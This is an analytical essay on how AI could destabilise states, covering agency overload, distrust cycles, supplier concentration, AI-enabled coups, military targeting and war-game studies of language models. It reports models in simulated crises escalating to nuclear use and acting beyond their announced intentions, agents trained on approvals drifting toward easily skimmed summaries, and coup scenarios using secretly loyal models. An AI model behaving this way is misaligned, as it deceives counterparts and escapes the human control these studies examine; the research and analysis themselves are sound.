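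Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work is under way. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but a tired reviewer may not read them, and the explanations may be wrong.

Developers could also unintentionally make the problem worse. If they train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce confident, simple summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

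An agency can reduce the burden by limiting what an agent may do without permission. If the agent has to stop only before a serious step, such as ending someone's payments, the official can spend the whole six minutes on that step. But a step that looks harmless, such as a search that misses a payslip, can determine the result without the agent asking for permission.

The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules for AI systems also apply to agents. Once Article 14 takes effect, the people overseeing a high-risk agent must therefore be able to interrupt it. Interrupting it will help if someone notices a problem in time, but it will not replace the month's rent of a claimant whose payments have already stopped.

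Software could do some of the checking instead. If a second model caught 90% of the 500 errors in the example, 50 would remain, far fewer than hurried officials leave. The agency would make better decisions, but officials would have an even smaller part in making them.

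## Internal instability: how automation could unsettle a state

Internal instability weakens a state. Its signs include riots that the police cannot contain, tax rules that change from week to week, and a defeated president who refuses to leave office.

A change of government that follows the rules is not instability. When the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair, an election followed and the state carried on. War between states is a separate danger because it comes from outside, although a foreign power can exploit existing divisions.

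A regime that nobody can remove is close to the opposite of an unstable one. It may keep order for decades, and people may suffer under it because it is stable. Instability can also be good for the people who live through it, as the collapse of the dictatorship was for many East Germans.

### Agencies flooded with submissions

Anyone may appeal a decision, comment on a proposed rule or ask for public records. Writing takes effort, so most people don't bother, and officials can usually read what arrives. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that language models remove this limit. One person can now produce thousands of different, plausible letters at almost no cost, and agencies often have a legal duty to process each of them.

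Even a small excess of appeals over capacity creates a growing backlog. Suppose an appeals office can decide 1,000 cases a week and receives 900. If AI raises the number of appeals to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after a year 5,200 people are waiting. At 1,500 appeals a week, the backlog reaches 26,000 after a year, and a new appeal takes six months to reach the front of the queue.

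The office could filter the appeals it receives. Suppose 600 of the 1,500 weekly appeals come from mass campaigns, and a filter removes 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the other 900. That leaves 915 appeals, which the office can handle, but the filter turns away 45 people with a genuine case every week. A filter that looked for machine-written text could reject far more genuine appeals, since many people with a good case will have asked a language model to help write theirs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to protect themselves with complicated forms or faster processing for a fee, which favour people with time and money.

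The best-documented floods of public requests and comments happened without language models. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had filed under invented names.

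These floods wasted officials' time and made public comments a poor guide to public opinion, but they did not stop the government from working. The commission repealed the rules, and Maricopa County held its next election.

Agencies can use AI to read public submissions faster, though errors in the software would then affect who gets heard. They can also change how they consult people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest online platforms where people vote on short statements, or panels of randomly chosen citizens. Mass-produced text has much less influence on either method, but agencies would still have to check that each participant is a real person.

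### Distrust and defensiveness

Activists in Maricopa County demanded documents because they distrusted the election. Officials who receive more demands than they can meet have a reason to make documents harder to request, and people who already suspect a cover-up will take that as confirmation.

Automated decisions can start the same cycle of distrust. A system refuses someone a benefit and nobody explains why. The person appeals, goes to a newspaper or avoids giving the agency any more information. Officials see this as hostility or cheating, so they disclose less and check more, which gives people more reason to distrust them. Some of these steps occurred in Robodebt, where officials withheld information while complaints grew.

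A larger example is China's Covid health app, which gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could confine someone to their home. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the system quarantined people without a clear explanation or workable appeal. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. In November that year, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions. The government lifted most of the restrictions in December, but it also detained some of the protesters. People were angry about the lockdowns themselves, so it is hard to know how much the app contributed to the protests.

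A cycle of this kind does not have to end in collapse. Suppose a scandal lowers trust in an agency by 10 points, and the agency's defensive reaction to each loss of trust causes a further loss *g* times as large. If *g* is less than 1, the total loss is

10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.5, trust falls by 20 points and then settles. With *g* at 1 or more, each loss is at least as large as the one before, and trust keeps falling until something interrupts the cycle. Courts and public inquiries interrupted it in Australia and the Netherlands, but they took years. Each step of the cycle is well documented, but nobody has measured *g* for an automated agency, so it remains a conjecture that the cycle could unsettle a whole state.

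### Many ministries with one supplier

When ministries run separate systems, a government can cope when one fails by lending that ministry staff from the others. Suppose there are 12 ministries, each of which loses its software on 2% of days, and the government can manage as long as no more than three are down at once. If the failures are independent, four or more ministries will be down together on about one day in 39 years. If all 12 instead use one supplier whose service also fails on 2% of days, they will all be down together about seven days a year, and none will be able to lend staff to the others.

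The nearest real case involved ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres lost systems they relied on. Most services recovered within days, partly because staff still knew how to work without the computers. A ministry that had given most of its casework to AI agents might not have enough staff left to work without them.

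Systems from different suppliers can also fail together if they react to one another. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid run by AI agents, in which trading agents copy one another and make the energy market volatile. Engineers can use such scenarios to see what could go wrong, but not to estimate how likely it is.

A supplier might also cut off a government on purpose, for example in a dispute over payment or over how officials may use its model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that relies on a company's model gives the company some authority over public values, because the company decides what the model will and will not do. Buying from several suppliers reduces these risks, unless the suppliers all rent computers from the same data centre.

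### The dictator's information problem

Dictators want to know what people think, but they punish people for saying it. Some have tried to get round this with secret opinion polls and petition systems. Machine learning seems to offer a better way, because software can scan millions of messages for signs of discontent.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could leave dictators more deluded. Frightened people censor themselves, so a model trained on what they write underestimates public anger. The reassured ruler keeps unpopular policies and silences the remaining critics, and the next model is trained on even more distorted data. Democracies use biased software too, but there the opposition, the press and the people it harms can point out the mistakes.

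Farrell (2023), who co-wrote the essay, later called its arguments "plausibility claims" and described a study that tested a similar idea in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive posts.

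Yang found that self-censorship made such software worse at recognising dangerous language. This would matter most in a crisis, when people start to write things they had not dared to before. Training the software on more Weibo posts hardly helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, made it significantly more accurate. People also keep inventing puns and coded phrases to get past the censors, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, so the training data go out of date.

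The study supports only the first half of the argument, because it tested how well software censors posts, not whether rulers make worse decisions. Newer language models may have less of this problem, since developers train many of them on text from around the world, including the kind of uncensored writing that helped in Yang's test. But what Chinese speakers write abroad is an imperfect guide to what people in China would say if they were free to.

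A mathematical model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* supports the second half, in which repression leads to bad decisions, though it does not involve AI. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes the consequences of losing power worse. The dictator therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely. Good software might free a dictator from having to choose between loyalty and competence, because it could give competent advice without being able to mount a coup. It would not help if its developers were afraid to let it deliver bad news.

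Surveillance also creates false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It would catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat. The police can pursue everyone flagged and anger thousands of innocent people, or raise the threshold for suspicion and miss some real opponents.

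Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms, few enough for the police to investigate them all. Their other reasons for doubt are better, namely that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

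Iran's experience suggests that surveillance can fail. The government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

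Someone who wants to seize a state normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, technicians to control communications and officials to keep the ministries running. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could do much of the work of a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, and the loyalty would remain hidden after the army or the civil service adopted the model. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and influence the public.

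A plot is much easier to hide when it needs fewer people. If a coup needs 200 accomplices and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. With 20 accomplices, the chance is 67%.

Cyberattacks may be the first part of a coup that AI can take over. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The post predicts that other companies' models, and eventually freely available ones, will gain similar abilities, which could let a small group disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. However, plotters who shut down a capital's telephone network would still have to persuade or force people to obey them.

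Governments would have powerful AI too, and could use it to find the weaknesses first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose safeguards, such as training models to refuse to help with a coup, testing them for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single person controls the most capable systems. No known coup has depended on AI in the way they describe, so their argument is a forecast based on what past coups required and what AI may soon be able to do.

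### Several crises at once

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) considers how lesser harms might add up to a catastrophe. Bales assumes that, initially, no single group dominates the world, AI changes society slowly enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions. The argument then rests on three claims: that AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; that these harms make one another much worse; and that together they cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one.

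Harms can make one another worse when they require the same people to respond. Suppose a government has 100 emergency specialists. A cyberattack on hospitals would need 60 of them, and a disease outbreak would need 70. The government could deal fully with either, but it would be 30 people short if both happened in the same month.

Bales describes four ways in which AI could leave a society less able to respond to its problems:

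- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and attempted coups.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

A society weakened in these ways might let a small group take lasting power, or drift into leaving its main decisions to AI systems. It might also fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthier society could have resisted.

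The evidence for Bales's argument gets weaker with each claim. AI already causes several of the harms on Bales's list, and Covid showed that one emergency can leave little capacity for others. But Covid also put almost every government under severe strain at once, and very few collapsed. Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI and concentrates on harms that add to each other, but acknowledges that harms can also cancel out. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade legislators to pass rules that prevent other harms. Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study, and the argument does not support a stronger conclusion.

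### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and political order suggests that AI can make a regime more stable. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

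These purchases make it hard to tell whether facial recognition works. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police do not control. From 18 weather measurements, they identified the conditions in which unrest was most likely, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in the country. They then asked whether such weather led to less unrest in places whose police already had more facial recognition. In their main estimate,

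effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23*A*

where *A* is how far a prefecture's stock of police AI is above or below the average, and everything is in standard deviations. In a prefecture with average AI, favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. In one with a stock one standard deviation above average, the effect is 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

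Beraja and colleagues found no clear effect on unrest when bodies such as hospitals and schools bought AI. This suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology and having fewer protests. They also found that companies with security contracts in places with recent unrest went on to develop about 49% more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers, so repression may help to fund better AI.

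The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the usual 5% level in versions that account for differences in population. The police also chose where to install the technology, so some other difference between the prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

The study is compatible with the idea that AI misleads dictators. It measured unrest in each quarter, not how people felt, and its data end before the blank-paper protests of 2022. Facial recognition identifies people who have already come out to protest, a task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI can do well. Facial recognition could keep small protests rare for years while anger grows unnoticed.

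### Collapse or permanent control

A state cannot be collapsing and under unbreakable control at the same time, so anyone who warns of both has to say which comes first, or which states will face which danger.

| Mechanism | States most at risk | When the danger arises | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded agencies | Open states with a duty to answer the public | As soon as writing costs almost nothing | Observed without AI, but no state has been unsettled |
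| Distrust and defensiveness | States with weak courts and inquiries | After harmful decisions that nobody corrects | Separate steps observed, full cycle only conjectured |
| One supplier | Highly digital states with few alternatives | Once staff can no longer do the work | Observed with ordinary software, imagined for AI |
| Misled rulers | Repressive states | After years of censorship | Poor data shown in tests, bad decisions only modelled |
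| Coups with few accomplices | States whose armies and offices run on AI | Once AI can replace the accomplices | Imagined |
| Combined crises | States with little spare capacity | When several harms coincide | Overload observed, existential catastrophe imagined |

Bales allows that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or that it might weaken a state until an authoritarian coup succeeds, after which the new rulers use AI to make the state strong. The second possibility requires the AI to still work after the crisis. Rulers who take over a country with an unreliable electricity supply and no working tax office will struggle to run a surveillance system.

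The dictator's information problem suggests the reverse order, with firm control first and a sudden collapse later. If Farrell and colleagues are right, a human dictator who relies on AI is less likely to rule forever, because the software hides the discontent that eventually brings the regime down.

Better AI could weaken that argument by inferring what people really think but are afraid to say. In Yang's test, the improvement came from data from a social network that the censors did not control. A single dictatorship can collect such data from freer countries, but if every country were under the same kind of control, there would be no new uncensored data to collect.

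## Automated decisions about the use of force

A government cannot undo a mistaken missile strike the way it can repay a wrongly withheld benefit. Of all the decisions a state could delegate to machines, those about the use of force could lead most directly to mass death. A single mistaken strike can kill hundreds of people in minutes, and a mistake that started a nuclear war could kill many millions.

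A government could start a war by accident even if it holds free elections, nobody has lost control of the state, and its software works as instructed. The unintended harm would be vast, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

Armed forces can delegate three tasks to software:

- finding targets, such as a missile launcher in satellite images
- choosing which targets to attack, in what order and with which weapons
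- deciding whether to escalate, for example by starting a war or using nuclear weapons

Software already helps to find and choose targets. Political leaders still decide whether to escalate, but they may rely on software for warnings and advice. A program can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. For example, a program that recognises every tank in a photograph may be useless for predicting how an enemy will react to losing those tanks.

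### The pressure to act quickly

Suppose officers need ten minutes to check whether a missile warning is real, but the missiles would arrive in eight. The officers could respond without checking, let software respond, or wait and risk losing their own weapons. If their government buys faster software, its rival has to prepare for faster attacks and will want faster software too. Both governments might prefer to leave such decisions to people, but neither can be sure that the other is doing so.

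On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm, partly because it showed too few missiles for a real first strike. A system that retaliated automatically could have started a nuclear war because of a technical fault.

A leader may also have a reason to give up control deliberately. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that an automated system can make a nuclear threat more credible. An enemy is more likely to believe a threat that nobody can cancel, but this also means nobody could stop a strike launched by mistake.

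### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources to help officers plan attacks. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

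Spending half an hour checking each of a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers working a twelve-hour shift. A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, therefore does not prove that nobody checked them. The public does not know how much time was actually spent on them.

On that first day, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that more than 120 children were killed. Other counts are higher, including the 182 deaths reported by Iranian state media.

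Strong evidence indicates that the missile was American. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment indicated this and that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

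The cause is less certain, because most public information about it comes from anonymous officials. Gizmodo reports that officials told the New York Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the naval compound was a fixed site it already knew about. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that nobody read the note and the military's computer systems did not share information.

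Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to AI. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The headline goes further than the officials, who named AI as one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

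These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the wrong label in the database years ago, and officers could then have trusted Maven's recommendation without checking how old the label was.

The Pentagon has not settled the question. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

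Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision in this case. If so, an officer had formal authority over the strike, but had little effective control if they saw only a recommendation and an outdated label.

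Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites earlier American errors in Afghanistan, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. These cases show that armed forces can attack the wrong target without AI. AI could still make such errors more common if it lets them attack more targets without checking each one as carefully.

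### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have studied escalation by asking language models to play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in 150 games. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

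All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Developers have long since replaced all these models, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training strongly affects how a model behaves.

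Payne used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which each player led a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once a crisis became serious.

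In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack, a large-scale strike on the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. The players could make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

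GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one and a large campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. When a leader escalates that far, a misunderstanding or a technical fault can be enough to cause all-out war.

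### One question at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the details and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and no model chose to use them in more than 2%.

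Part of the gap between this result and Payne's is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A low rate per decision can therefore add up to a high rate per crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from two players provoking each other.

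The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes did not. Models advising North Korea chose nuclear options 31% of the time, compared with about 10% for those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries threaten nuclear use more readily than others.

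The language a model reasons in can change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, although the question was in English both times. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs, whatever the language.

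Simple instructions can also make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about ways to calm the crisis reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

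That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Nuclear actions occurred in only about six in ten games without the instruction, and in none with it. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it cannot distinguish a wise adviser from one that always recommends giving way.

### Whether the games predict anything

A sceptic can reply that these experiments show how models play games, not how they would advise a government. No real lives are at stake, and the researchers' instructions often encourage aggression. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians in the instructions. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so a president who asked the same models directly might also get a refusal.

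The multiple-choice format may also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The models often proposed diplomacy backed by pressure, which is closer to what a real adviser might suggest.

People don't face real consequences in war games either, yet they seem to play more cautiously. Rivera and colleagues cite studies in which human players took more steps to avoid or reduce conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, directly compared models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they first acted out a discussion between the players. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the scenarios they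 gave the models, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

We therefore can't use the studies to estimate how likely an AI adviser is to recommend nuclear war. They are better evidence that its advice can change for reasons that should not matter, such as the language it reasons in. Newer models may be more consistent, but a government would need to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and data.

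### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. By August 2026, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some commitment to human control, according to Jensen and colleagues.

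These promises cover the final decision but not the warnings and advice that come before it. A language model's list of ways to retaliate could leave out the option of waiting for more evidence, much as the health minister's brief left out the ambulance report.

The American government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. However, a later administration can replace this policy. None of these commitments stops governments from using AI in conventional attacks, which could also lead to nuclear war.

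It is also hard to check whether a government is keeping its promise. Other countries can count its missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether an AI model wrote its president's list of options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody has a way to verify that an advanced model will not escalate a conflict catastrophically. Even two countries that wanted to keep an agreement could break it if their models gave bad advice in a crisis.

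### How AI could prevent mistakes

Human control has been less safe than it may look. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this could partly be luck. If the risk of nuclear use had been 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without it would still have been about 45% (0.99⁸⁰). Petrov showed good judgement, but a different officer might have passed the warning on.

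AI could help by checking warnings quickly. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 100,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If a second system confirmed every real attack but only 1% of the false alarms, an alarm from both systems would have about a 91% chance of being real. In most false alarms, the second system would give leaders a reason to wait.

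As with appeals against automated decisions, this works only if the second system does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

AI might also have prevented the strike in Minab. Semafor cites a Reuters report that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A program could search such listings, compare old and new satellite images and warn officers about every target near a school or hospital. It could do this for a thousand targets a day, work that would otherwise require a large staff.

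There is little public evidence so far that military AI has protected civilians. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather and other difficult conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved considerably since then.

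The effect of AI on targeting depends largely on how commanders use the time it saves. If software cuts the work on each target from an hour to ten minutes, the same staff can approve six times as many targets or spend the other 50 minutes on each one looking for reasons not to attack. An army that fears a faster enemy will be tempted to approve more targets.

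## Why states answer to citizens, and what automation could change

The first two premises of the existential argument are that states answer to their people partly because they need them, and that AI can remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence a government. They do so openly when they vote, protest or go to court, and without trying because the government needs their work and money. Even a dictator who ignores every petition must keep enough people alive, trained and willing to work.

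Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no state has ever managed without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the idea directly. The available evidence comes from states that needed their people either less or more than usual.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, according to research cited in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). A government that relies on these taxes has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy people earn more. It also needs most people to pay without resistance, since it cannot send an inspector to every home.

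Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year, of which 72 billion comes from workers' pay and spending. A month-long general strike would cost it about 6 billion. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and the government taxed the profits instead, the same strike would cost the government 0.6 billion, and it could afford to wait for the strike to end.

A government also needs soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it cannot badly mistreat the groups they come from, because these forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would let a government keep control with far fewer people.

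Officials and judges decide how strictly to apply the law. American drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, which is illegal, and the police usually let them. Tesla's driving software picked up the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall it. Bullock and colleagues use this example to warn that cheap automated monitoring could hold everyone to the law as strictly as Tesla was. They add that strict enforcement would expose bad laws and put pressure on legislators to change them. This pressure would work only if legislators still answered to citizens.

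### When soldiers refuse orders

Kulveit and colleagues give no examples of soldiers refusing orders, but there have been several. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A military court jailed him, and other units carried out the order. Iran's security forces, by contrast, obeyed orders in January 2026 and shot large numbers of protesters.

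These cases suggest that refusal saves people only if enough soldiers refuse, or if the right ones do. But rulers cannot be sure in advance how many will refuse, and that uncertainty may deter them from giving some orders.

AI systems can refuse too, as several language models did when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But whoever controls a model can retrain it or replace it with one that complies, which is much harder to do with an army. Soldiers also each decide whether to obey, whereas a single model controlling every weapon would probably refuse everywhere or nowhere.

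### The rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a government needs its citizens less. According to Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other countries.

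Ross drew on case studies to explain how oil could keep an undemocratic government in power. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and prevent independent businesses and associations from forming. It can also pay for a larger army and more secret police.

Some political scientists think that education and skilled work make people better able to organise and demand democracy. Oil can make a country rich without giving most of its people either, so they may be less able to do so whatever the government does. AI could have a similar effect, because a data centre, like an oil field, employs few people for the money it earns.

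### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the idea on data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and asked whether its fuel exports predicted its score five years later. He allowed for other influences, including average income, the Muslim share of the population and how democratic the country already was. In simplified form, his result was

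democracy score = −0.035 × (fuel exports as a percentage of GDP) + other influences

In Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 46% of GDP in 1995, oil would lower the score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not.

Taxes seemed to explain only a small part of oil's effect on democracy. When Ross accounted for how far each government relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect fell by 17%. Higher taxes went with more democracy a year later, but the link disappeared after two or three years. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

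Comparing countries can be misleading. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when it found oil, so its difference from Sweden does not show the effect of oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) centred on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, greater resource wealth went with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no "resource curse".

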